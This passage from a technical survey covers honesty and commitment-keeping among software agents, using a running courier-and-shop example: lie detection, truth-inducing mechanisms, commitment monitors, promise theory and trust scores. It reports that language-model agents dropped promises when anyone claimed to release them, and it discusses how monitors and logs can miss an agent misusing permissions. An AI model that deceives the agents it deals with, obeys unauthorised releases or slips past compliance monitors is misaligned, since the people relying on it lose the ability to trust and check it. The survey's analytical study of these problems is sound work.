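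- Bait: how much the hearer would gain by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if the speaker kept its word.
- Switch: how much the hearer would lose if it followed the proposal and the speaker betrayed it.
- Edge: how much a speaker that planned to betray the hearer would gain if the hearer followed the proposal.

A classifier combined these values with the wording of the message. Out of 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, it flagged 20, and 19 of those were lies. When asked to judge the messages directly, the language model Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost half of them, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

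Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal whose payoffs it could calculate. Its high precision depends partly on the wording, so the result does not show how well the classifier would detect lies from payoffs alone. The only false alarm was a message from a player who could have gained in the short term by betraying an ally but kept the promise.

### Rules under which the truth pays

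Designers can set rules under which an agent gains nothing by lying, instead of working out whether a lie would benefit it. In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine telephone companies bidding to carry a call, with the lowest bidder winning. If the winner is paid its own bid, a company that could carry the call for 18 cents a minute has a reason to bid more. If the winner is paid the second-lowest bid instead, a company's bid affects only whether it wins, so it does best to bid its true minimum. When the 18-cent company wins against a rival bid of 20 cents, the customer pays 20 cents a minute, 2 cents more than the winner's minimum.

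Negotiations over shared work are more complicated. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, describe two postmen who can exchange letters before they set out. In one example, the post office is on a loop of eight streets, each of length 1. Postman B has a letter for the corner opposite the post office, four streets away. Postman A has one letter for a corner one street from the post office and another for a corner three streets from it in the other direction. Working alone, each would have to walk a distance of 8.

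If both declare all their letters, they toss a coin, and the loser walks the loop and delivers everything. Each walks 4 on average and so saves 4.

Suppose A hides the letter for the nearby corner, so that its declared round is only 6. If the rules allow only a fixed division of the letters, A cannot be expected to deliver B's letter, since that would mean walking 8. B has to walk 8 anyway and can deliver A's declared letter on the way. A then delivers only the hidden letter, walking 2 and saving 6.

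The lie stops paying if the postmen instead agree on a weighted lottery, in which A delivers all the declared letters with probability p and B does so otherwise. The negotiation procedure gives both the same expected saving on their declared rounds:

6 − 8p = 8 − 8(1 − p)

so p = 3/8. But A has to deliver the hidden letter even when it wins the lottery. Its real expected walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25.

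| What A does | Rule | A's expected walk | A's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares both letters | either | 4 | 4 |
| Hides the nearby letter | fixed division | 2 | 6 |
| Hides the nearby letter | lottery for all declared letters | 4.25 | 3.75 |

The lottery also discourages A from inventing a letter, because B may win the job of delivering it and ask for it. If the penalty is large enough, the risk is not worth taking. A could instead invent a letter that it could write on the spot, and Rosenschein and Zlotkin show that such a decoy can benefit A even under the lottery. They prove that the lottery makes all of these lies unprofitable when tasks are "concave", meaning that an extra task never adds more work to a larger set of tasks than to a smaller set contained in it. Sending faxes meets this condition if the only work is connecting to each destination, but delivering letters on an arbitrary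 map does not.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also distinguish lying about oneself from agreeing to a task and not doing it. They assume that agents cannot break such agreements, so the rules protect sincerity about letters but not consistency between what an agent says and does.

### Paying for truthful reports

A shop may also have reasons to lie about a courier it has used. Jurca and Faltings, in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, point out that agents can improve their relative standing by giving others bad reports. They propose brokers that sell reputation information and buy reports, but pay for a report only if it matches the next one about the same agent.

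If a courier delivers with probability p each time, it behaves the same way on two consecutive jobs with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is at least one half, so if the next shop is truthful, a truthful report earns payment at least half the time on average.

However, this average hides cases in which lying pays better than telling the truth. If a courier delivers 90% of the time and jobs are independent, a truthful shop is paid for 82% of its reports, while a shop that always reports a delivery is paid for 90%. After a missed delivery, a truthful report has only a 10% chance of matching the next report. Jurca and Faltings avoid this problem by assuming that the courier will repeat its behaviour, which fits a courier that persistently cheats better than one whose van occasionally breaks down. Shops in their scheme buy information about the courier's reputation before dealing with it, so they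 would know which report was more likely to earn payment.

Paying more for a match on a rare report would help. If a matching report of a delivery earned 1/0.9 and a matching report of a failure earned 1/0.1, either report would earn 1 on average when jobs are independent. Any tendency for the courier to repeat its behaviour would then give the truthful report a higher expected payment.

In a simulation with 10,000 trading agents, 1% of which lied in their reports, the truthful agents became richer than the liars. The scheme assumes that most agents already tell the truth, because if most lied in the same way, their reports would match and the brokers would pay them.

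### Incentives and dispositions

The postman that declares all its letters under the lottery would hide one under a fixed division. Its statements under the lottery are sincere, but it has no stable disposition to be sincere. Rosenschein and Zlotkin state explicitly that their rules make deception irrational but do not forbid it.

*Honesty, Trust, and Rational Communication in Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments* (Lam, 2004) offers a simple model of the difference. A sender compares its temptation to lie with a threshold that Lam calls its sincerity. The temptation depends partly on the gain from lying and on how easy the hearer is to deceive. A courier with a threshold of 5, for example, tells the truth when the temptation is 3 and lies when it is 8. If the shop has dealt with the courier only at temptations up to 3, it can infer from a perfect record that the threshold is at least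 3, but not whether it is 5 or 50. In Lam's adaptive version, a sender's threshold falls after hearers have believed it many times and rises when it fails to win trust.

A shop that needs one delivery under well-designed rules may not care about the courier's disposition. Incentives can make even a courier with no record believable, and they still apply if the owner replaces the courier's program overnight. Disposition matters more when the shop cannot see the courier's payoffs, or expects to rely on the courier in situations the rules do not cover. It also matters on the courier's last job, when there is no future business to protect.

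Judging by incentives alone would also make the shop doubt a courier that tells the truth against its own interest, much as the Diplomacy classifier flagged the loyal ally. To find such a courier, the shop can ask questions it already knows the answers to. For example, if it knows that the north bridge is open, it can ask a courier whose owner profits from the south bridge whether the north bridge is open.

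## Consistency between assertions and actions

A delivery is easier to check than a belief, because agents other than the courier can see it. But the shop and the courier still have to agree on what the courier promised. The statement "I will deliver by noon" doesn't specify whether the shop has to pay first, whether the courier may withdraw, or who can release the courier from the promise. Agent researchers settle these points with commitments, which are publicly recorded obligations of one agent to another. Singh wanted agent messages in general to have this kind of public meaning.

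### The parts and life of a commitment

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor owes the creditor the consequent (the outcome) if the antecedent (the condition) becomes true. If the courier offers to deliver by noon provided that the shop pays by 9:45, the commitment is

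C(courier, shop, paid by 9:45, delivered by 12:00)

The shop does not have to pay. Likewise, a merchant's commitment to supply a coffee for $9 does not oblige the customer to buy it.

Deadlines determine when a promise has failed. If a courier has not delivered by 11:00, the statement "delivered by 12:00" is false but can still become true until noon. Without a deadline, the courier could always claim that it was still going to deliver.

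A commitment is conditional until its condition holds, and then becomes "detached", which means that the debtor now owes the outcome unconditionally. If all goes well, the courier's promise produces this log:

| Time | Message or event | Seen by | Commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Courier makes the offer | both | conditional |
| 9:30 | Shop pays | both | detached |
| 10:00 | Van leaves the depot | courier | detached |
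| 11:30 | Parcel reaches the shop | both | satisfied |

The message at 9:00 creates the commitment, the payment activates it, and the delivery discharges it. It can also end in other ways:

| What happens instead | Final state |
|---|---|
| 9:45 passes without payment | expired |
| Courier cancels at 9:15, before payment | terminated |
| Shop releases the courier at any time before delivery | terminated |
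| Courier cancels at 10:15, after payment | violated |
| Shop pays, but noon passes without a parcel | violated |

The courier may withdraw as long as the shop has given nothing in return. Once the shop has paid, withdrawing breaks the promise unless the shop releases the courier from it.

### How a monitor decides

A monitor is a program that reads events and updates the state of each commitment. It must receive the message that created the commitment, any cancellation or release, and every event that affects the condition or the outcome.

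After each event, the monitor works out what is left to do. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, write r/e for what remains of a requirement r after event e. If the requirement is payment followed by delivery, then

(pay · deliver)/pay = deliver

(pay · deliver)/deliver = 0

Here 0 means that nothing can now meet the requirement. Each event can happen only once, so a delivery that comes first rules out the required order. Writing ⊤ for a requirement that events have fully met, the monitor applies these rules to a commitment with condition r and outcome u:

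- If r/e = 0, the commitment has expired.
- If r/e = ⊤ and u/e = 0, the debtor has violated it.
- If u/e = ⊤, the debtor has discharged it.
- If r/e = ⊤ and the outcome is still open, it is detached.
- Otherwise, it continues with r/e and u/e in place of r and u.

For the courier's promise, the clock reaching noon also has to count as an event.

Venkatraman and Singh (1999), in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, showed that a participant can check compliance from its own log of messages, without a central record or access to anyone's code. Their example is a fish market in which an auctioneer announces a price, sells if exactly one bidder accepts, raises the price if several do, and lowers it if nobody does.

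The agents have no shared clock, so each keeps a list of counters, one for every agent. It adds one to its own counter at each step and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. A recipient raises its counters to match any higher ones in the message. One message is later than another if none of its counters is lower and at least one is higher. In the example, two bidders' refusals carry the lists [1, 2, 0] and [2, 0, 2], so neither is later. These lists can show that payment came before delivery, but checking a deadline, such as delivery before noon, requires an ordinary clock that both sides accept.

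The creditor can usually decide alone whether the debtor complied. If a bidder backs out of a successful bid, the auctioneer can tell at once. A bidder who accepts the price and gets no fish may not be able to tell whether the auctioneer broke a commitment, because a second bid would have released the auctioneer, and the bidder may not have seen one. The bidders can find out whether there was a second bid by pooling their logs. In a market where everyone shouts, anyone present can check compliance.

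A log can prove that an agent broke the rules, but one correct exchange does not prove that it will follow them next time. Venkatraman and Singh assume that every message arrives and that nobody forges the counters. The second assumption is a problem for a trust model because an agent that breaks promises may also falsify records.

### When the logs differ

Two honest agents can disagree about whether one of them kept a promise. *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2012) describes a customer who pays for a book on a Monday. The bookseller has promised to deliver it within five business days after the bank verifies the payment. The bank verifies it on Wednesday but doesn't tell the bookseller until Friday. The customer expects the book by the following Wednesday, while the bookseller believes it has until the following Friday. On the Thursday in between,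 the book has not arrived, so the customer's monitor reports a violation, but the bookseller's does not.

Kafalı and Torroni use "misalignment" for cases in which two agents have different versions of a commitment, and "misbehaviour" for cases in which they have the same version and the debtor still fails to fulfil it. In their procedure, a customer whose book is overdue asks the bookseller for its version of the commitment. If the bookseller's deadline is later, the customer can adopt it and wait. If the versions agree, the search for the cause may continue with other agents, such as the bookseller's carrier. The procedure assumes that everyone answers honestly, so a dishonest bookseller could falsely claim that the bank's notice came late. The bank's own record of when it sent the notice would be better evidence.

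Messages can also cross, as when the courier cancels at 9:29 and the shop pays at 9:30, before the cancellation arrives. The courier logs the cancellation as ending a conditional commitment, but the shop logs it as a violation because it arrived after payment. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, propose that a cancellation should remove every commitment in the same transaction, whatever order the messages arrive in. The two agents then agree that the courier owes no delivery. But the shop has paid, so it needs a refund commitment that the cancellation does not remove.

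Sometimes the interested party cannot see the outcome. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who promises a client home delivery and hires a courier. The client sees the parcel arrive, but the shopkeeper does not. In their solution, the courier reports the delivery and takes responsibility for the report's truth. If all the participants agree to accept such reports, the shopkeeper's promise counts as kept.

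When an agent's action is checked through a report, the check depends on an assertion. A courier that reports on its own promise to deliver a parcel can break the promise and then lie about it. The client could confirm delivery instead, but a client who wants a second parcel has a reason to deny receiving the first. A receipt that both sign at the door is stronger evidence than either one's report.

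### Promise theory

Promise theory, which Mark Burgess proposed in 2004, is an alternative to commitments. It draws on work with software that manages computers without central control, and it treats a promise as a published intention, which need not create an obligation. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) restates its basic rule that an agent can make promises only about itself. The courier can promise to send a van at ten, but not that the bridge will be open. If delivery depends on the bridge, the courier has to make its promise conditional.

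The recipient also has to accept the promise, and it has effect only where the offer and the acceptance overlap. If the courier offers delivery at any time before noon and the shop accepts parcels only after eleven, the two can rely on a delivery between eleven and noon.

Each observer then assesses for itself whether the promise was kept. *Information and Causality in Promise Theory* (2020) treats this assessment as a function that assigns a promise the value KEPT or NOT-KEPT. In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) call a promise kept in absolute terms if every agent that knows of it judges it kept. They call it broken only if no reasonable observer among those agents could consider it kept, now or later. Many disputed promises meet neither condition. If the courier leaves the parcel with a neighbour at 11:50, the courier may record the promise as kept and the shop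 may record it as not kept. Anyone who uses such a record needs to know whose assessment it contains.

Bergstra and Burgess define deception as a published promise combined with a hidden intention that is incompatible with it. They call the hidden intention a "commitment", which in their work means something private. The courier that promised delivery while its van was booked elsewhere fits this definition. If the agent drops its hidden plan, the deception becomes an ordinary promise, and only the agent knows of the change. This happened when the better-paying customer cancelled and the courier delivered after all.

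Promises about a period of time are harder to monitor than promises about a single event. If the courier promises to keep a parcel below 5°C all morning, a shop that reads the thermometer once an hour can miss half an hour of warmth. Burgess uses the sampling theorem from signal processing to argue that an observer has to check twice as fast as the other agent can change. Agents of similar speed cannot all check one another this often, so they will miss some lapses.

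Burgess also holds that a recipient let down by a provider has only its own policy to blame, because it could have arranged an alternative. That is good advice for a shop deciding whether to book a second van, but it does not help to assess the courier, which said it would come at noon and did not.

### Announced commitments as a stand-in for intentions

A trustor may want to know whether a promise is likely to be kept before the deadline. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, model this decision for a user and an autonomous delivery vehicle. Event-B is a method for building a model in stages and proving that it keeps certain properties. In their model, the user can trust the vehicle with a task only if three conditions hold:

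- The vehicle is able to do the task.
- The user knows about the vehicle's abilities.
- The vehicle has committed to doing the task for the user.

The third condition is necessary because a nearby vehicle with a full battery may already be busy. Ideally the user would check the vehicle's intentions, but Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah think that full access to them would violate privacy and good software design. They use publicly announced commitments instead, and represent each as either true or false.

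As printed, the table of commitments covers only combinations of user, vehicle and task that the user already trusts, so the third condition would block every new combination. The table should presumably cover all possible combinations.

Even with that corrected, an announcement is a weak substitute for an intention, because the courier that lied at nine would have the value "true", just like a sincere one. The proofs show that the model satisfies its own rules, but not that a vehicle intends to do what it announces. A single true-or-false value also cannot distinguish an offer still awaiting payment from a delivery the courier already owes.

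### Hard cases

Suppose the van breaks down at half past ten. The shop has paid and has no parcel at noon, so the monitor reports a violation. The courier's action did not match its assertion, but this damages its integrity only if it had reason at nine to expect the failure. Burgess notes that agents can over-promise by accident or on purpose, for example by promising ten parking spaces to twenty cars. A courier that promises ten noon deliveries with a van that can manage six will miss four even if the engine never fails. To judge whether the courier had reason to expect the failure, the shop would need the position log, the repair record and a count of the courier's other promises at nine.

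Events can also make a promise pointless. In the fish market, the auctioneer releases the bidder from paying if the fish have spoiled. Similarly, if a flood closes the shop at ten, the shop can release the courier without damaging the courier's integrity. The evidence is the release message, provided it came from someone entitled to send it. Agents may not check this. In the simulated workplace of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger language models dropped promises when anyone told them directly that they were released.

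Or the shop's owner may happen to pass the depot and collect the parcel. Telang and colleagues would count the commitment as satisfied, because they consider only the outcome and not who brings it about. Bergstra and Burgess consider it plausible, though not strictly necessary, to require some causal link between the promiser's behaviour and the outcome. A measure of coherence needs that link, because the courier said it would deliver the parcel but never had to. The depot's record would show that the owner took the parcel, so this case should count neither for nor against the courier.

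If a promise is violated only when its outcome becomes impossible, a courier that says "I will deliver soon" can never violate it, because "soon" sets no deadline. On Bergstra and Burgess's definition, the promise is broken once no reasonable observer would still call the delivery soon, perhaps after a week. Until then, nobody can tell whether the courier's coherence has suffered. The courier's earlier use of the word can help. If its last twenty "soon" deliveries all came within two hours, a two-day delay is hard to reconcile with what it normally means. A platform could avoid the problem by making couriers choose from a list of delivery times. Otherwise, the couriers that make the vaguest promises will have the fewest recorded violations.

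A courier that promises its only van for the whole morning to both a shop and a bakery cannot keep both promises. *A process algebra based framework for promise theory* (2007) allows an agent to add a promise only if it conflicts with none of its existing ones, and makes the agent responsible for ensuring this. A real courier may not check for conflicts, and its coherence is damaged as soon as both promises become unconditional, because no action can match both. The courier need not have lied, since it may have overlooked the first booking. The two messages together prove the conflict, but the shop and the bakery each have only one until they compare logs. There would have been no conflict if the courier had offered the van to whichever customer paid first and both had known the terms.

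Now suppose the courier's terms let it cancel with notice by 10:00 if it refunds the payment by noon. The notice clause belongs in the outcome:

C(courier, shop, paid by 9:45, delivered by 12:00 ∨ (notice by 10:00 ∧ refunded by 12:00))

A courier that gives notice at 9:50 and returns the money has done what it said, even though this would count as a violation under the simpler version of the commitment. The evidence is the terms the shop accepted, the time the notice arrived, and the refund. Repeated use of the clause may still reveal insincerity. If the courier cancels whenever better-paid work turns up, it probably never firmly intended to deliver.

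Finally, the courier may arrive at 11:55 and leave a box of cakes outside the shop's back gate in the rain. *GenCoord* (2026), a system in which language-model agents coordinate physical tasks, distinguishes fulfilling a commitment from succeeding at the original task. The courier has arguably fulfilled its commitment but failed at the task. If "delivered" meant only "brought to the address", its action matched its assertion. Its sincerity is in doubt if it knew that the shop expected someone to hand the box over and planned from the start not to. The shop could check what the courier does for other customers who use the same wording, and whether leaving the box outside saved it time or money. The two may just have understood the word differently.

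### What current agent protocols record

Language-model agents now use protocols that produce some of the records a monitor needs. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. An exchange begins with a description of what is on offer, called a tool descriptor in MCP and an "agent card" in A2A. The calling agent then sends a request with its parameters, and the other side returns a result. Any of these messages could carry a digital signature.

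| Record | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card or tool descriptor | the provider claims an ability | that it has the ability, or has promised to use it for anyone |
| Request | what the caller asked for | that the other agent agreed to do it |
| Result | what the other agent reports | that the report is true |
| Signature | which key signed the message, and that nobody has altered it since | that the sender believed it or will act on it |

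Shi and colleagues recommend secure logging at every step, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. But even a complete log of permitted actions may not show whether an agent did what it said it would do. In one of their examples, an agent with permission to read email may use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Both could appear in the log as the same authorised action. A monitor would also need a record of what the agent had promised to do, which messages it opened and where it sent the contents.

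Some newer designs record commitments explicitly. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents exchange reports on their work and verify outcomes, and this evidence can change a commitment's state. An agent that has taken on a task can pass part of it to another agent under a second commitment. If the second agent fails, the first closes the second commitment and may find a replacement, while unaffected work continues.

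In Venkatraman and Singh's scheme, when a courier delegates a delivery, its own commitment ends and the new carrier takes on the commitment instead. A courier could then make promises freely and hand them all to unreliable carriers without violating any. If the courier's commitment to the shop stays in force, as in the chains of the 2026 design, a missed delivery still counts against the courier.

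GenCoord adds physical checks of whether an agent has received an object and whether it has completed the work it declared complete. Software that controls the whole environment can make these checks by looking up where the object is. For a real parcel, a person or a scanner at the shop door has to record the delivery, and a courier that carries the scanner can scan the parcel without leaving it at the shop.

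## Scoring kept and broken promises

Once the shop has a scan or a signed receipt for every delivery, it can summarise a courier's history in a number. The simplest is the share of promises the courier has kept. In *Who can you trust*, Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos (1999) used this share to help agents choose partners in a game where anyone can lie about their next move.

### A game with announced moves

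In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, players choose without communicating, so they make no promises to keep or break. Schillo and colleagues let them announce their moves and choose whom to play with. Each round has five steps.

1. Every agent pays a stake. An agent that has lost all its points drops out.
2. In random order, agents propose a game and announce the move they intend to make. The others reply whether they want to play and what they would do, and the proposer picks a partner.
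3. The partners play. Neither has to make the move it announced.
4. Each agent learns the results of the agents in its neighbourhood, but not everyone's.
5. The agents collect their winnings.

No authority punishes an agent for deceiving its partner, but an agent with a bad record may not find another partner, and then it loses its stake for the round. *Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies* (2000) relates the same approach to electronic commerce.

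The model comes from Schillo's thesis, *Vertrauen und Betrug in Multi-Agenten Systemen* (2000). It uses the usual payoffs, so an agent that cooperates gets 3 if its partner also cooperates and 0 if its partner defects. One partner first sends a small table showing what it will do if the other cooperates or defects. The other replies with the move it intends to make. Both then reveal their binding moves at the same time.

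Schillo defines the honesty of an agent Q as

E(Q) = interactions in which Q did what it announced / all of Q's interactions

Another agent sees only some of these interactions. If it has watched n of Q's games and Q kept its word in e of them, it estimates the chance that Q will keep its word next time as

p = e/n

An agent that kept its word in 15 of 20 observed games therefore gets 0.75. This measures assertion-action consistency, not sincerity.

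Schillo measures altruism separately from honesty, as the share of interactions in which an agent cooperates even though the other player may defect. An egoist can therefore be perfectly honest by announcing that it will defect and then defecting, like the courier that openly sold places in the queue. A player's partner needs both its announcement and its honesty score to predict its move. The table shows what an agent that plans to cooperate can expect, assuming the other player is equally honest whatever it announces.

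| Other player's announcement | Its honesty | Chance that it cooperates | Expected payoff from cooperating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Defect | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

A player that almost always breaks its word is as predictable as one that almost always keeps it, because the game has only two moves. A courier that promises to arrive at noon has more ways to break its promise. It may arrive at one o'clock, the next day or never, and the shop can't tell from a low score which to expect.

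### What the simulation showed

Schillo and colleagues used 54 agents, six for each combination of three levels of honesty and three of altruism. Half of the agents could use a method called TrustNet to ask others for reports about possible partners. The other half, the control group, relied on their own observations.

Agents with an altruism of 0.1 did best at first, because the cooperative agents had not yet learned to avoid them. The agents with an altruism of 0.99 that could ask for reports needed about sixteen games to learn whom to play with. Those in the control group took about eight rounds longer to overtake the egoists. Reports helped less when agents could watch more of the population directly. Schillo's thesis likewise found that exchanging information brought a gain of more than 15% and helped most when agents had few observations of their own.

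The control group is more relevant to a shop that keeps its own records. It overtook the egoists without any reports, which suggests that watching what others do can be enough if agents have time to learn.

The experiment provides less evidence about honesty. The published scores group the agents by altruism and combine all three honesty levels, so the successful cooperators included agents that often broke their word. Since the agents tracked both altruism and honesty, the scores also don't show how much the honesty estimate contributed.

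The estimate e/n also has weaknesses. A courier that has kept its only promise scores 1, ahead of one that has kept 95 out of 100. A promise broken three years ago counts as much as one broken yesterday, and a parcel five minutes late counts as much as one that never arrives.

### Honour as a set of probabilities

Debenham and Sierra (2008), in *Unifying Trust, Honour and Reliability*, keep a separate probability for each possible outcome of a promise. They write

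P(φ′ | φ)

for the probability that the trustor will observe φ′ after the trustee has promised φ. If the courier promises to deliver an order by noon, the shop might expect the full order with probability 0.6, part of it with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.1. Honour is a summary of these probabilities.

Debenham and Sierra's agents negotiate with one another, and honour concerns what they say while negotiating. A separate measure, trust, covers signed contracts. An agent may promise a discount to a customer that accepts a deal, or threaten to do something if the customer refuses. Threats count because they too describe what the speaker will do. If a courier threatens to stop serving a shop that rejects its new prices but then keeps serving it, the courier's action does not match its assertion, even though the shop is relieved.

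The probabilities change when the shop observes an outcome. Debenham and Sierra (2008), in *An Agent Architecture for an Uncertain World*, give the observed outcome a new probability d and then change the rest of the distribution as little as possible. They measure the change by relative entropy, which for old probabilities p and new probabilities r is

Σ r_j log(r_j / p_j)

When only one probability is fixed, the smallest change is to scale all the others by the same factor. Suppose the courier fails to deliver and the shop raises the probability of no delivery from 0.1 to 0.2. The shop then multiplies the other two probabilities by 0.8/0.9, which gives about 0.53 and 0.27. Debenham and Sierra do not specify d, so the designer has to decide how much one observation should count.

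### Decay and similar promises

Debenham and Sierra give the example of a customer who stops going to a butcher and gradually becomes unsure whether the butcher still keeps promises. In the absence of news, each probability therefore moves towards a limit:

new P = (1 − ν) × limit + ν × old P

A higher ν, which lies between 0 and 1, means slower decay. If the trustor knows nothing else, its estimates decay toward complete ignorance, where every outcome is equally likely. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, ν is 0.9, and the shop estimates a 90% chance of full delivery. The estimate falls to 84% after one quiet period and 53% after ten. The DEAR model also made the shop less confident about a courier it had not used for a while, but here the prediction itself changes.

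The limit that an estimate drifts towards can be more informative than ignorance. If the shop knows that couriers in its city deliver in full 80% of the time, it can let its estimate for an unused courier drift towards 80%.

The model also learns from promises about other things. A customer whose butcher has broken promises about red meat might expect the same with poultry. Debenham and Sierra measure the similarity of two concepts by their positions in a hierarchy of categories:

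Sim = e^(−κ₁l) × (e^(κ₂h) − e^(−κ₂h)) / (e^(κ₂h) + e^(−κ₂h))

Here l is the number of steps between the concepts, h is the depth of the narrowest category that contains both, and κ₁ and κ₂ set how much l and h matter. Red meat and poultry are close because both belong directly to the fairly narrow category of meat.

Suppose the courier made another promise, ψ, and the shop observed ψ′. For each possible outcome φ_i of the promise φ, the shop calculates

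s_i = P(φ_i | φ) + (1 − |Sim(ψ′, ψ) − Sim(φ_i, φ)|) × c

and then divides every s_i by their sum. The expression in brackets is largest for the outcome that deviates from its promise about as much as ψ′ deviated from ψ. The factor c is another similarity value, which limits the effect when the two cases concern very different things.

For example, suppose a courier fails to deliver some furniture, and a shop then updates its estimates for the courier's parcel deliveries. In this example, full delivery has a similarity to the promise of 1, partial delivery 0.5 and no delivery 0.

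| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After, if furniture is remote from parcels (c = 0.2) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| After, if furniture is close to parcels (c = 0.8) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

One failure with furniture quadruples the expected risk for parcels if the two are close. That seems excessive for a courier with a long record of delivering parcels, so a designer could scale down the added amounts.

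In the paper on honour, Debenham and Sierra use a version without the factor c and combine it with decay. When it is the only update, this version has the further problem of underrating a courier that delivers every order in full. Each delivery adds 1 to the figure for full delivery, but also 0.5 to the figure for partial delivery, because the two outcomes are similar. With ν = 0.9 and ignorance as the limit, the estimates settle at 64% for full delivery, 33% for partial and 2% for none, however many orders the courier delivers. The method that gives the observed outcome its own probability avoids this, provided the designer lets d approach 1.

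Debenham and Sierra describe an alternative that uses how the trustor values each outcome. After a bad experience with a supplier's cheese, a customer could lower the expected value of the supplier's promises about wine, then find the smallest change in the outcome probabilities that produces this lower value. They leave open how far the expected value should fall.

### Distance from an ideal

For one of their three measures of honour, the trustor writes down an ideal distribution, the best it could reasonably expect of the trustee. Honour is then

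H = 1 − Σ P_ideal(φ′ | φ) log(P_ideal(φ′ | φ) / P(φ′ | φ))

The sum is the relative entropy between the ideal and the estimate. It is zero when they match, so the highest possible honour is 1, a value Debenham and Sierra chose arbitrarily.

Suppose the shop's ideal probabilities for full, partial and no delivery are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and its estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the terms are

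0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.365

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = −0.110

and zero for no delivery, because its ideal probability is zero. The sum is 0.255, so honour is about 0.745. With logarithms to base 2 it would be 0.63, so two shops can compare scores only if they use the same base.

Other estimates measured against the same ideal give stranger results.

| Estimated chances of full, partial and no delivery | Honour |
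|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.745 |
| 0.999, 0.001, 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.98 |

The courier that delivers in full 99.9% of the time scores lower on honour than the one that does so 60% of the time. Honour falls with any distance from the ideal, and the first courier makes far fewer partial deliveries than the ideal includes. If its estimate for partial delivery approached zero, its honour would fall without limit.

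The shop can avoid penalizing excellent couriers by giving full delivery an ideal probability of 1. The formula then reduces to 1 + ln P(full), which always rises as full deliveries become more likely. But two couriers that deliver in full equally often would get the same score, even if one brings half the order on the other days and the other brings nothing.

### Expected preferability

The second measure needs no ideal distribution. For every outcome, the trustor estimates how likely it is to prefer that outcome to what the trustee promised:

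H = Σ P(prefer φ′ to φ) × P(φ′ | φ)

An agent can therefore gain honour by doing better than it said, but there are limits. In Debenham and Sierra's example, a customer whose grocer promised a 10% discount on tomatoes may be delighted with 15%, but a 95% discount could put the customer off buying there.

The score depends heavily on how the trustor treats an outcome that exactly matches the promise. If it counts a match as 0.5, because it prefers neither, then a courier that says noon and always arrives at noon scores 0.5. Another courier says three o'clock but also always arrives at noon, which the shop is almost certain to prefer, so it scores nearly 1. The accurate courier gets the lower score even though both arrive at the same time. Counting a match as 1 would raise the accurate courier's score to 1, but the measure would still not distinguish its accuracy from the other courier's caution.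 The measure may suit a shop that likes deliveries to arrive earlier than promised, but it is a poor measure of coherence.

### Certainty of execution

Debenham and Sierra's remaining measure is meant to reward consistency among the outcomes that the trustor finds acceptable. The trustor first selects every outcome whose probability of being preferred to the promise exceeds a chosen threshold. It then rescales the estimates for these acceptable outcomes so that they add up to 1. If P₊ stands for the rescaled probabilities, honour is

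H = 1 + (1/B) × Σ P₊(φ′ | φ) log P₊(φ′ | φ)

where B is the logarithm of the number of acceptable outcomes, or 1 if there is only one.

Suppose the shop accepts only one outcome, a parcel handed over at the counter, and the courier manages this one time in ten. The rescaled probability is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Since log 1 = 0, honour is 1 + 0 = 1. The result would be the same if the courier delivered every time or once in a thousand attempts. If it never delivered, the calculation would divide zero by zero.

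Now suppose the shop also accepts parcels at the back door.

| Deliveries to the counter | Deliveries to the back door | No delivery | Honour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The courier that fails nine times out of ten gets the highest score, while one that never fails gets zero because it uses both doors equally.

The formula matches Debenham and Sierra's description, which restricts the measure to uncertainty among acceptable outcomes. A shop could use the measure to decide where to put its staff once it knows a parcel is coming. To decide whether to hire the courier, the shop also needs the total probability of an acceptable outcome, which the rescaling removes. If the shop estimates this total by counting, it is again using the share of promises kept.

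### Information as distinct from promises

A courier can leave earlier to keep its promise to deliver by noon, but it has no such control over whether its statement that the roads are icy is true. Debenham and Sierra sometimes treat promises and statements alike, describing all information as a commitment that the world is in some state. However, they use a separate measure, called reliability, to judge information.

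Suppose the courier warns that the roads are icy. The shop had thought there was a 30% chance that its deliveries would be late, and the warning taken at face value would raise this to 90%. If the courier's reliability is r, the shop's new estimate is

r × 90% + (1 − r) × 30%

so r = 0.8 gives 78%. Later the shop learns the actual state of the roads, which would have justified an estimate of 60%. The value of r that would have produced 60% is 0.5, and this is the courier's observed reliability. With more than two possible outcomes there may be no exact match, and the shop takes the value of r that brings its estimate closest by relative entropy.

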